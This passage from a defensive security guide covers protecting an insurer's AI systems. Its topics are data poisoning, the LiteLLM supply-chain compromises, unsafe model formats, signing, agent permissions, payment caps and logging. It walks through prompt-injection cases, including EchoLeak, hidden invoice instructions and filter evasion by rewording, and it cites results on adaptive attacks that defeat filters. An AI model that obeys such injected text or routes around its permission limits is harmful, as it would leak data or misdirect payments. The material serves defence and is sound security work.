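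Even so, the study is a good reason to distrust any rule that accepts a dataset if less than a certain percentage of it looks bad. For the 13-billion-parameter model, a limit of 0.1 per cent would have let through about 155,000 documents of the kind Souly and colleagues used, over 600 times as many as the attack needed. A limit of 250 documents would not be safe either, because an attack aimed at another behaviour or kind of model may need fewer.

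System A is not a language model, so the number 250 does not apply to it, but a percentage rule would fail for a related reason. Suppose the insurer accepts a training set if its checks flag fewer than 600 of the 600,000 claims, or 0.1 per cent. A fraud ring files 300 false claims for cracked phone screens. These are only 0.05 per cent of all claims, which is under the limit, but if the data contains only 900 genuine claims of that type, the ring has supplied a quarter of the model's training examples for cracked screens.

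The insurer should therefore look at groups of claims instead of the total. A script can list the claim types that have grown fastest since the last release, and the claims that share a bank account, phone number or repair shop. A fraud investigator then reads a sample. The insurer can also leave the last six months of claims out of the training data, which gives investigators time to find the false ones, though the model will be slower to learn new kinds of fraud.

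### Notebooks, training servers and packages

Data scientists do much of their work in notebooks, documents that mix code, results and notes and let the user run the pieces of code in any order. Notebooks work well for exploration but poorly for building models for release, because two people can run the same notebook and get different models, and authors tend to paste passwords into them. The insurer can let its data scientists explore in notebooks and still require that every released model come from reviewed scripts that a build system runs on a clean machine.

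The training server holds the claims data and, for a few hours, the new weights. It should be able to reach only the training store and an internal copy of the approved packages, so that a malicious package that gets in can't send the data or weights out over the internet.

Malicious packages are a real danger. Most machine-learning code depends on dozens of packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public collection, and installers fetch the newest version unless someone tells them otherwise. In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway through which a program can send requests to many different model providers. The malware collected passwords and keys. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked the files, and estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of all LiteLLM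 installations were taking whatever version was newest. (LiteLLM's managers put the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI runs the index and published a breakdown of the time.)

Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that attackers got into LiteLLM's build system through a vulnerability scanner called Trivy, which the system ran without pinning it to a specific version. A compromised copy of the scanner ran in the same environment as the release credentials and read them. A blue team that adds scanners to a pipeline should treat them like any other package and deny them access to publishing keys.

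A lock file is one of two settings that would have protected most of LiteLLM's users. It lists the exact version and hash of every package, and the installer rejects anything that does not match. PyPI warns that a common command, pip freeze, does not produce a lock file because it records only names and versions. The hashes matter because, until recently, someone with a stolen publishing key could add a new file to an old, trusted release. Willison (2026) quotes PyPI's July announcement that it now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old.

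The other setting is a cooldown, which makes the installer ignore any version published in, say, the last three days, so that other people have time to find malware in it. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so the team needs a way to bypass it for those. Some update tools do this automatically.

A simpler protection is to depend on fewer packages. When attackers compromised the model company Mistral's official Python package in May 2026, LiteLLM was unaffected because it called Mistral's service directly, without loading the package.

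### Unsafe file formats

Python programmers have long saved models with pickle, Python's built-in way of storing objects. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python carries out while it loads the file. These instructions can call any function on the machine. An attacker can insert a call that downloads malware, and the model will still load and give normal answers.

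A weights-only format such as safetensors has no place for such instructions. The file contains a header listing the name, shape and number type of each block of weights, followed by the weights. The loader copies the weights into memory without running any code from the file. This removes one attack, but the weights can still contain a backdoor. Downloaded models may also come with separate code files that describe how to use the weights, and these need the same review as any other third-party code.

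Changing format can take some work. The insurer's data scientists had saved System A's data preparation steps, such as turning dates into numbers, in the same pickle file as the model, so they would first have to rewrite those steps as ordinary code.

If the only available copy of an outside model is a pickle, the team can open it on an isolated machine with no network connection, convert it to a format that cannot hold code, and discard the original. The NSA guidance advises against running any imported model straight away in the company's normal environment, and suggests scanning it for malicious code in a separate development zone. Scanners look for suspicious function calls, which attackers can disguise, so a clean scan is weaker protection than a code-free format.

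### How signing works

A hash is useful only if the person checking it knows that the expected value is genuine. Signing solves this with a pair of keys: a private key that makes signatures and a public key that can only check them. For System A it would work like this:

1. The build system computes the hash of every file in the release (weights, settings and preparation code) and writes the hashes into a list.
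2. It uses the private key to compute a signature from that list.
3. It stores the files, the list and the signature together. The serving software already has the public key.
4. Each time the serving software is about to load the model, it computes the hashes again, compares them with the list and checks the signature with the public key.
5. If anything fails to match, it refuses the new files, keeps the previous release running and raises an alert.

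The insurer has to check the signature when it loads the files. If it checked only when it first copied them to the server, an intruder could replace them afterwards without anyone noticing.

People often treat a valid signature as proof that a model is safe. Three separate claims are involved, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
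| The file is unaltered | Its hash matches the one in the signed list | Someone may have tampered with the model before the build system signed it |
| The file comes from the named publisher | The signature checks out against the publisher's public key | Someone may have stolen the private key or taken over the publisher's build system |
| The model behaves safely | Tests of its behaviour | A backdoor may stay silent until someone uses the trigger |

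A signature supports claims about where a model came from and whether it has been altered since signing, but not about how it behaves, because a company can sign a poisoned model.

### The October 2026 compromise of LiteLLM

After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, by its chief executive, Dholakia, describes a pipeline that ran scans in isolated environments, published to PyPI without long-lived credentials and signed its Docker images (ready-to-run copies of the software). Seven months later, that pipeline built, signed and published malware. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the company's account of how this happened.

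| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May | A settings file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents goes into a public code repository. LiteLLM removes the file and marks its keys for revocation, but never revokes the master key. |
| 10 October | An attacker uses the key to enter the tool and takes a GitHub access token from it. The token belongs to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation, where the company keeps its code. |
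| 10 to 21 October | The attacker collects more tokens, including those of two engineers, and points the release process at a malicious repository. |
| 21 October, 11:40 | The pipeline publishes version 1.107.0. |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM notices. |
| 13:23 | PyPI downloads have stopped by this time. |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM has removed the Docker images. |

Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the cloud security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads. The malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for programs that never used LiteLLM. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models the accounts could access. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

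Revoking the master key in May would have stopped this attack. Deleting the file was not enough, because anyone could have copied the key while it was public. A token with fewer permissions would have limited the damage, because the agent tool only needed to propose code changes but could change anything in the organisation. Two-factor login did not help, since GitHub accepts such a token without asking for the second factor again.

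LiteLLM normally required an account locked to a physical device in its office to approve each release. That week it had relaxed the rule to publish more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release, and the attacker had the tokens to act as both. But Wang acknowledges that anyone with the owner's token could have removed the original rule anyway. An approval step offers little protection if an attacker can disable it with a stolen account.

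Checking signatures would not have exposed the malicious LiteLLM release, because the company's own pipeline had signed it. A three-day cooldown would have protected users, since the release was gone in under three hours. A lock file still pinned to the previous version would also have protected them. In November LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with keyless signing, which uses a short-lived key tied to the build system's identity. This leaves no long-term key to steal, but an attacker who controls the official pipeline could still get a valid signature.

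### Vulnerabilities in AI-serving software

Gateways and model servers also have ordinary security flaws, and organisations often install them in a hurry. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a Wiz scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet, of which 9.6 per cent accepted a default master key or required no login. Wiz also found that one connection point accepted any made-up token as a valid login, and that a feature for adding custom safety filters let a logged-in attacker run code with full control of the machine. A gateway usually holds the keys to several model providers and sometimes to the company's cloud account, so an intruder who takes control of one can gain access to those as well.

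The blue team's existing vulnerability process can cover this software once the inventory lists it. For example, a version scan would find a LiteLLM gateway running any version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, which LiteLLM says contain a SQL injection flaw in the code that checks keys. The scan would miss a default master key, so someone also has to check the settings. The team should keep gateways, model servers and notebook servers off the public internet unless customers need to reach them.

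Organisations may have to patch these tools within days. LiteLLM says attackers with AI agents can use a public fix to find the flaw it repairs. It now sends fixes for its most severe flaws through a private registry before publishing them. Organisations that rely on the public version will get those fixes later and have less time to install them before attackers read them.

### Protecting stored weights

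A thief who copies System A's weights can test false claims against the model on their own computer until it accepts some. The insurer should encrypt the weight files, keep the encryption key in a separate system and give read access only to the build system and the serving software. Programs that query the model should get only the answer they need, because detailed scores help an outsider work out how the model produces them.

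The NSA guidance goes further and calls for two-person access to the weights, dedicated hardware for the keys and an isolated network zone for storage. It says its practices apply most to high-threat, high-value environments. A company whose main asset is a model that cost millions to train should probably follow all of it. The insurer's claims data, on the same server, is worth more to a criminal than the weights, and ordinary access control protects both.

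The insurer also needs to archive a copy of each release and store its hash elsewhere, so that it can go back to the last good version if a new one has problems.

### The insurer's checks at each release

For System A, the head of claims is the business owner and the lead data scientist is the technical owner. The hours below are the insurer's estimates of staff time for one release.

| Check | Who can override it | Staff hours |
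|---|---|---|
| The copy of the claims matches its recorded hash and the row count in the database | Nobody; the team takes a new copy | 0.5 |
| A data scientist and a fraud investigator review fast-growing claim types and changed labels | Head of claims | 6 |
| A second data scientist reviews changes to the training code | Nobody | 2 |
| Packages match the lock file, and the scanner finds no serious known flaw | Head of the blue team, for at most 30 days | 1 |
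| The new model passes tests on claims that investigators have already settled | Head of claims | 5 |
| The signature is valid when the serving software loads the model | Nobody; the previous release stays in use | 0.5 |
| The head of claims and a member of the blue team approve the release | Nobody | 1 |

The total is 16 hours a release, or 64 hours a year, after about 20 working days to set up the scripts, storage and signing. Reviewing the claims and testing the new model, the two checks that need judgement, take up most of the hours for each release. The automated checks take about two hours together, so dropping them would save little time.

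The settled claims used in the tests need separate storage and write access, or someone who can alter the training data could alter the tests to match. The testers run the old and new models on the same claims and read those that the old model flags and the new one passes. If 40 of those are for cracked phone screens, something has gone wrong with the data. This comparison will not find a backdoor if none of the test claims contain its trigger. The NCSC principles advise planning for a sudden rise in a model's error rate, and warn that the model cannot be relied on to detect the rise itself. The insurer therefore also has investigators check a random sample of claims that System A scored as safe.

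An override must be in writing, with a reason, a name and an end date, and the person who asks for it cannot approve it. The account that can change the pipeline's settings belongs to neither the data scientists nor the developers. Staff use it only for that purpose, and any use alerts the blue team.

### Signs that the process has decayed

Teams tend to drop checks like these gradually, because skipping one usually has no visible consequence. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 studies of technical debt, meaning shortcuts that save work now and cause trouble later. It identifies 31 types in AI systems and notes that many stay hidden while their effects spread through connected parts. The blue team therefore has to look for skipped checks, perhaps once a quarter.

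Exceptions are the easiest place to start. A check no longer applies in practice if nobody signed the exception to it, the same manager has renewed the exception four times, or a "temporary" exception has no end date. If exceptions cluster just before deadlines, the checks are probably taking too long, and the team should speed them up before people find a way round them.

When a dataset's owner leaves, nobody is responsible for noticing that a supplier has changed the data or that a contractor still has write access. The team can automatically compare the list of owners with the staff directory and block any training job that uses a dataset without a current owner.

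Some signs are visible only on the servers. For example, if the hash of a running model matches no signed release, somebody copied the file there by hand. If a data reviewer has not questioned any claims in two years, the data may be clean, or the reviewer may have stopped checking it. The blue team can test this by adding a few obviously false claims to the next copy of the data, with the head of claims' agreement, and removing them before training.

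Keys on the revocation list should be revoked within a day. LiteLLM correctly marked its exposed master key for revocation in May, but the key still worked in October. Staff should take a key off the list only after they have tried it and seen it fail.

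## Limiting what AI applications and agents can reach and do

Release checks protect the fraud model (System A) from tampering before anyone runs it. The customer assistant (System B) and the invoice agent (System C) are mainly at risk while running, because anyone who can send them text can attempt a prompt injection. The insurer cannot stop every attempt, so it also has to limit what a successful one could do.

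### How an email could expose a company's files

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using the emails and files its user can read. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an outsider could have used the flaw to steal confidential data by sending an employee a single email. The email read like ordinary business correspondence but contained instructions for the assistant. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents, and its answer could carry details from those documents to the attacker's server. The employee did not have to click on anything.

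Copilot could read the documents because the employee could. The attacker had no account at the company and used Copilot's access instead. Security specialists call a program a confused deputy when an attacker gets it to misuse permissions that the attacker lacks.

Aim Security reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the public announcement in June. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes strip certain links and images from incoming content and reportedly let customers restrict Copilot's use of external communications. Microsoft had already had a filter meant to catch such emails, but the researchers worded theirs to get past it.

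### Filtering text or limiting permissions

An input or output filter is a separate check that blocks suspicious text going into or coming out of a model. It is often a small model trained on known attacks. A permission limit is a rule in ordinary code that allows or blocks an action, whatever text led to it.

The hidden text in the invoice gives System C a different bank account. A filter may miss the text if the attacker rewords it. A permission rule only compares the account number with a list of approved accounts, and no wording can change the list. However, the rule would pass a false invoice for $900 from an approved supplier.

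*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 defences, some of them against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. Attacks succeeded over 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. Many published defences against prompt injection had previously shown attack success rates near zero, but mostly in tests against fixed lists of known attacks. The researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attackers, who study how a defence responds and change the attack until it works. Some of the attackers were programs, and more than 500 people took part in a competition. Of the four defences that were filters, three let through more than 90 per cent of the attacks and the fourth 71 per cent. Stacking several filters did not solve the problem.

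Unlike most criminals, these attackers had large computing budgets and an attack program that received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. Someone emailing invoices to System C would get little feedback, and each failed attempt might alert the blue team. The next malicious invoice therefore has less than a 90 per cent chance of success, but the insurer would still be unwise to rely on a filter alone to stop an email from triggering a payment.

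Models have become harder to hijack since then but are still vulnerable. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87 per cent of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries and 66 per cent at the maximum budget.

Filters are still worth having. Nasr and colleagues consider them easy to deploy and useful against unsophisticated attacks, which probably make up most of those an insurer will face. The blue team can also learn from a blocked message that someone is attempting an attack. The choice of filter matters, though. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), attacks on an undefended agent succeeded 17.5 per cent of the time. Two filters each reduced this to 7.5 per cent, but the agent completed 90 per cent of its tasks with one and only 40 per cent with the other. All the results are multiples of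 2.5 per cent, which suggests about 40 test cases, so small differences between defences mean little.

Output checks in ordinary code can be stronger than filters that rely on a model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an adaptive attacker to run more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations meant to keep secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in the application's code, which examined each response before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is most dependable when the programmer knows exactly what to look for. System B's software could withhold any answer containing a policy number that does not belong to the logged-in customer, but it could not recognise every sentence that reveals a customer's medical history.

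Permission limits have been tested less often against adaptive attackers. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, a program that checks each of an agent's tool calls against a set of rules. Attacks succeeded 25.8 per cent of the time without Progent. With it, standard attacks succeeded 4.2 per cent of the time, and an attack designed to get round Progent succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack, from 45 per cent to about 26 per cent.

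This is weak evidence that permission limits can withstand a determined attacker. The test used a small model and one kind of adaptive attack, which may have been a poor one, and the researchers work for a company that sells agent security. A better argument for permission limits is that an attacker cannot defeat a fixed rule just by rewording a message, but has to find a harmful action that the rule permits. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders in industry, government and civil society ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance when asked what the field should work on, although some of the paper's authors work for companies that could profit from the recommendation.

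The insurer should therefore use a filter to reduce the number of attacks and permissions to limit the damage from those that get through.

### Identities and credentials

Each agent needs its own account. An agent that runs under an employee's login can reach everything the employee can, and its actions will appear in the logs as the employee's. If several agents share an account, the blue team cannot suspend one without stopping the others. Security staff use the term "non-human identities" for the accounts, keys and tokens that software uses. The insurer gives System C its own account and replaces its access to the whole accounts mailbox with access to a single folder of invoices.

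The agent's credentials should also expire quickly. A key in a settings file works until someone revokes it, and LiteLLM took more than four months to do that. System C's software would instead prove its identity to the insurer's login system at the start of each job and receive a token that works on one system for, say, 15 minutes. A thief who copied the token would have little time to use it. The software should attach the token when it calls a tool and keep it out of the prompt, since an attacker may be able to make the model repeat anything in the prompt. Short-lived tokens do not stop prompt injection, because a hijacked agent still has a valid token.

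### The internal AI tool in the Binance theft

An AI tool with broad access can also help an intruder who has already taken over an employee's computer. On 29 October 2026 thieves stole cryptocurrency worth about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises the company's report on how they did it.

In June an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets clicked on a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned who did what on the team. In September they offered another engineer a fake job, and during an interview they had the engineer download a coding assignment containing malware. On 20 October they used this engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take over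 the machines of two wallet engineers. One of those machines held a token for deploying software. Nine days later the attackers used the token to run a malicious script, and Binance's wallets began sending them coins.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion by 3 November. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the claim.

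Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element of the attack was the victim's own AI tool. The attackers otherwise relied on a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, none of which required an AI model, Segal said.

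The published details support Segal's argument, but Muncaster and Constantin do not report how the attackers got from the AI tool to the two computers. The attackers may have used prompt injection, or the tool may already have had access to both computers. If it did, limiting it to the rights of the person using it might have stopped the attackers there. A deployment token that expired within an hour might have been useless by 29 October, although attackers who still controlled the engineer's computer might have obtained a new one. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

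### Tools, records, outbound traffic and money

The software around an agent should list the tools the agent may call and refuse all others. Narrow tools are safer than general ones. A tool that looks up one supplier by number exposes one record at a time, while a tool that runs any database query exposes the whole database and defeats much of the purpose of the list. The list can also restrict how a tool is used. For example, System C might be allowed to send email only to addresses already in the supplier records. The blue team should also look for indirect ways around the list. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, found that an agent could sometimes carry out a forbidden operation through a command that was on its list.

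When an application retrieves records, it should use the access rights of the person who asked. In a poor design, System B can read every customer's records, and its system prompt tells the model to discuss only the customer who is logged in. A successful injection could remove that restriction. A safer design works like this:

1. The customer logs in, and the insurer's server stores the customer number for that session.
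2. The model's output requests the customer's policy records.
3. The software adds the stored customer number to the request and ignores any number in the model's output.
4. The database returns only that customer's records.

An attacker who hijacks the conversation can now see only the records of the account they logged in to. For staff documents, the software should check permissions each time someone asks a question, because people change jobs and lose access. Permission checks would not have prevented EchoLeak, because the employee was allowed to read everything Copilot retrieved.

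Limits on outbound traffic make it harder for an attacker to receive stolen data. The agent's software should be able to connect only to approved addresses, and chat windows should load images only from those addresses. In EchoLeak, data could leave through an approved Microsoft service, so the team also has to check whether approved services will pass data on to others. A company may not see a hosted agent's traffic at all. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. The outbound request came from the provider's servers, so the customer's own monitoring could miss it.

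A person should approve actions that are hard to undo, such as paying a new bank account or deleting records. The agent can look up a supplier or draft a reply without approval. The approval screen should show the payee and amount as the payment system received them, rather than the model's summary, which an attacker's text may have influenced.

Spending caps limit the loss if other controls fail. The payment system has to enforce them, because an attacker could override an instruction in the prompt. They should limit the number of payments as well as the size of each, or an attacker can split a large sum into small ones. The insurer should also cap what it spends on the model, because a faulty agent can repeat the same step for hours and run up a large bill. For System B, each customer should have a separate limit. With only one overall cap, an attacker could use up the day's budget and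 shut the assistant down for everyone.

### Keeping private data, outside text and outbound messages apart

These measures each limit one capability, but combinations matter too. A widely used design rule is that no agent should have all three of these: access to private data, exposure to text from people the organisation does not trust, and a way to communicate externally. Practitioners often call this combination the "lethal trifecta". Copilot had all three, which made EchoLeak possible.

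An attacker can steal data through an agent that can read private data, read text from outsiders, and send information out. Removing any one of these abilities blocks this kind of theft. If the agent cannot send anything out, an attacker may distort its answers but will not receive the data. If it cannot reach private records, it has nothing confidential to leak. If it reads only text from trusted staff, an outsider has no easy way to give it instructions.

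System C breaks the rule because it reads suppliers' emails, can look up bank details and can send email. The insurer could split it into two parts. In the first, a model with no tools and no access to other records would read each invoice and fill in a form with the supplier number, invoice number, date and amount. Ordinary code would then check that each field has the right format and matches the supplier records, and pass the form to the second part, which prepares the payment. Hidden text in an invoice could still make the model enter a wrong amount, but the form has no field for passing on an instruction.

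Division is harder when outside text has to determine what the agent does. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reads an email and adds any meeting it requests to a calendar. They also note that these designs control only actions, so a malicious document can still produce a misleading summary that a person then acts on.

### What the limits cost in completed work

CaMeL is one of the strictest designs. It makes a plan from the user's request, keeps outside text from changing the plan, and tracks where each piece of data came from so that it can check every tool call. In *The Devil is in the Context*, CaMeL reduced attack success from 17.5 to 2.5 per cent, but the agent completed only 27.5 per cent of its tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares its own design with CaMeL and Progent. Of 629 attacks, none succeeded against CaMeL, four against SecureClaw and 24 against Progent.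 With no attack under way, CaMeL completed 30 per cent of 97 ordinary tasks, and the other two 61 per cent each. The comparison did not include an undefended agent, so it does not show how many of the task failures the defences caused.

Results for the same design vary widely with the tasks and the model. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks. The paper's own design, Argus, restricts an agent through the operating system. It usually blocks a single process or connection and lets the agent try another way. Argus reduced completed tasks by an average of only 0.7 percentage points.

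To measure the effect of individual settings, Zhu and colleagues gave six coding agents 23 programming tasks, planted malicious instructions in the files and tools the agents would use, and ran 2,500 trials with various protections on or off. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, from switching each setting on. "Work completed" is the share of checks on the finished work that the agent passed.

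| Setting | Change in attack success | Change in work completed |
|---|---|---|
| Block network access | −56.3 | −24.5 |
| Allow reading only | −7.5 | −34.0 |
| Allow only listed commands | −48.1 | −1.5 |
| Restrict which files the agent can use | −48.1 | +0.3 |
| Restrict outside tools | −28.1 | +0.5 |
| Skip approvals | +66.4 | +18.3 |

The table shows that a restriction can have a very small or very large effect on how much of their work agents can do. The settings can't be ranked against each other because the tasks differed from row to row. Blocking the network had a large effect because some of the tasks needed it. Of the 162 checks that agents no longer passed, 161 involved the network. Restricting files or commands had little effect because the agents could do most of their work with what remained.

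The insurer should therefore start by removing permissions the agent doesn't need. System C doesn't need to change a supplier's bank details to pay invoices, so removing that permission should barely reduce the work it completes. The insurer can check by running last month's invoices through the restricted agent in a test system and counting how many it still processes correctly. The insurer should also check the settings of any agent software it buys, because about half of the protections that Zhu and colleagues confirmed in 40 coding products were off by default.

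### The invoice agent before and after

Before the changes, an attacker who hijacks System C can send money to a new bank account until the insurer notices or its own account is empty. The insurer makes three changes to the payment system.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Payees and their bank details | The agent can alter them | Only staff can alter them |
| Largest automatic payment | No limit | $5,000 |
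| Automatic payments per day | No limit | 10 |
| Possible loss in one day | Everything in the account | $50,000 |
| Possible loss if the insurer finds the misuse after two days | Everything in the account | $100,000 |

The possible loss, or exposure, is the largest automatic payment times the number of payments a day times the number of days before someone stops them. At 10 payments a day of up to $5,000 each, one day's exposure is $50,000.

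This is the maximum loss, and most attacks would cost the insurer less. Since the agent cannot add a payee, the attacker needs control of an account that staff have already approved. The attacker might register as a supplier and send a few genuine invoices first, or break into a real supplier's business. If a hijacked agent overpays an honest supplier, the insurer can ask for the money back.

The calculation also depends on details of the set-up. If the payment counter resets at midnight, an attacker can make ten payments just before it and ten just after, taking two days' worth in a few minutes. The insurer should count payments over the previous 24 hours instead. Misuse that starts on a Friday evening could continue until Monday, so automatic payments should stop at weekends unless somebody is watching. The account that can change the caps must be separate from the agent's account.

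Suppose the insurer receives about 12 invoices on a typical day, three of them for more than $5,000. System C pays nine automatically and sends three to the accounts staff. The head of accounts payable might accept that extra work, but would probably object to a $500 cap that sent nearly every invoice to a person.

The payment caps do not protect data. A hijacked agent could still send suppliers' bank details to an attacker until the insurer also restricts whom System C can email.

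### When people approve everything

The $50,000 figure covers only automatic payments. A hijacked agent can also request a payment of $80,000, and the insurer will lose the money if an employee approves it without checking. People who see a long series of genuine requests tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. If the insurer required approval for all 12 invoices a day, its staff would see about 3,000 a year. With one fraud among them, someone who approved everything would be right 99.97 per cent of the time and would have little reason to check each one.

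In the coding-agent tests, Zhu and colleagues had a second model review the agents' requests. Attacks succeeded 29.2 per cent of the time with this review and 95.6 per cent without it. The tests did not measure how well people review requests, but tired staff who approve every one would leave the insurer close to the unreviewed rate.

The best remedy is to ask for approval less often. *LivePI* (2026) tested a check that flagged risky actions for review. No attack in its test suites succeeded, and the review rate on ordinary tasks was 0.89 per cent. Some of the rules were written for the same kinds of environment in which the attacks were run, so other organisations should expect worse results at first. *ClawGuard* (2026) allowed up to three approvals per task and counted any task that needed more as a failure. The insurer could set a similar limit when it tests a new agent, because an agent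 that keeps asking for approval probably has the wrong permissions for its job.

The remaining requests should be easy to judge. For System C, the screen could show the supplier's last five payments beside the new one and highlight any large difference. The approver should be able to tell whether the goods arrived. If a supplier asks by email to change its bank details, staff should phone the supplier on a number already on file and ignore any number in the email. The blue team can look at how often staff refuse requests and how long approvals take, since staff who approve an $80,000 payment in two seconds are probably not checking it.

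Approval queues also create pressure to loosen the caps. At the end of a quarter, when invoices pile up, someone may propose raising the limit for automatic payments to $20,000 for a week. That would increase the exposure from $50,000 to $200,000 a day. Any such change should require approval from the head of accounts payable, under the same rules as an override of a release check. The request should state the new exposure, and the payment system should restore the old limit automatically on the end date.

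## Logging AI activity and detecting attacks

The payment caps limit a hijacked invoice agent (System C) to $50,000 a day in automatic payments, so the insurer's total loss depends on how soon somebody notices. Blue teams already log sign-ins, network connections, file changes and the programs running on each machine. These logs can miss an attack on a language model because each step looks normal. If hidden text in an invoice makes System C overpay a supplier, the mail server records an ordinary email and the payment system records an authorised payment. The blue team needs a record of the prompt and the model's output to connect the two.

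A Microsoft post on responding to AI incidents describes signals that ordinary logs leave out, such as odd patterns in a model's output, a jump in user complaints and changed behaviour after an update. Many organisations don't collect these signals yet and may first hear of an incident from customers or on social media.

### What to record for each model call

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), lists the fields worth recording. OpenTelemetry, an open standard that many companies already use to monitor ordinary software, has standard names for most of these fields. It records each operation as a span, an entry with a start time, an end time and a set of named fields. The table pairs CoSAI's fields with the names in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

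| Field | OpenTelemetry name | What the blue team uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Start of the span | Putting events from several systems in order |
| Identity | None for the end user; developers add it | Finding out which customer, employee or agent made the request |
| Prompt | `gen_ai.input.messages` | Finding injected instructions |
| Output | `gen_ai.output.messages` | Finding leaked data and harmful answers |
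| Model version | `gen_ai.response.model` | Noticing an unapproved or changed model |
| Tokens | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` and `output_tokens` | Spotting bulk copying, or an agent stuck in a loop |
| Delay | Length of the span | Spotting overload, including deliberate overload |
| Retrieved documents | `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` | Tracing a bad answer to a planted or off-limits document |
| Tool calls | `gen_ai.tool.name` and `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Seeing what an agent did, and with which payee or amount |
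| Session number | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Grouping the calls that belong to one conversation or job |

The team has to save the output as well as the prompt, because running the same prompt again may produce a different answer and investigators will need the original as evidence.

OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model a program requested and the model that produced the response. The insurer can compare both with the version in its inventory and raise an alert when either differs. This check partly fills the empty Detect cell for System C's model in the AI Defense Matrix, though it won't detect a change in the model's behaviour if the provider keeps the same name.

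Two gaps in the standard matter for agents. Its companion document, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, adds the agent's name, number and version, but developers still have to record who the agent is working for. Automatic logging may also miss tools, because they tend to run in the application's own code. System C's payment tool runs there, so the finance developers have to write its log entries themselves.

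By default, OpenTelemetry does not record prompts, outputs, retrieved documents or the details of tool calls, because they are large and often sensitive. With these settings, the log would show that System C called the payment tool but not whom it paid or how much. Someone has to turn this recording on, ideally before an incident.

The standard is also unfinished. Boyu Wang (2026) of the software company TrueFoundry notes that the generative AI conventions moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August. OpenTelemetry has stopped maintaining the old copy, according to its notice *Moved*. Field names may therefore change, and a detection rule that looks for an old name will match nothing. The blue team may then assume there are no attacks because it sees no alerts. The insurer should stay on one version until it chooses to update, and test every rule on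 a sample record after each update.

Logs for the fraud model (System A) need fewer fields: the claim number, the model's inputs, the score, the release that produced the score and the account that requested it. CoSAI also recommends logging a model's confidence in its answer. Very low confidence can mean that a claim is unlike anything in the training data, and very high confidence on a doctored claim can indicate evasion.

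Besides model calls, the team should log every change to a system prompt, a tool list or a model version, and every message that a filter blocks.

### Sending the records to the existing SIEM

A security information and event management (SIEM) system collects logs from across an organisation and raises an alert when they match a rule. AI records should go to the SIEM the blue team already has, since an attack on System C also passes through the mailbox, the login system and the payment system. For the customer assistant (System B), the route might be:

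1. The assistant's software writes a span for each model call, retrieval and tool call.
2. It saves the full text in a restricted store and puts a reference to that text in the span.
3. It sends the span to a collector, a program that receives, edits and forwards logs.
4. The collector translates the span into the format the SIEM reads and passes it on.

The insurer may already have a collector for its other software. AI spans that follow the standard can go through it too, as Groves, an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, points out in the talk *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (2026).

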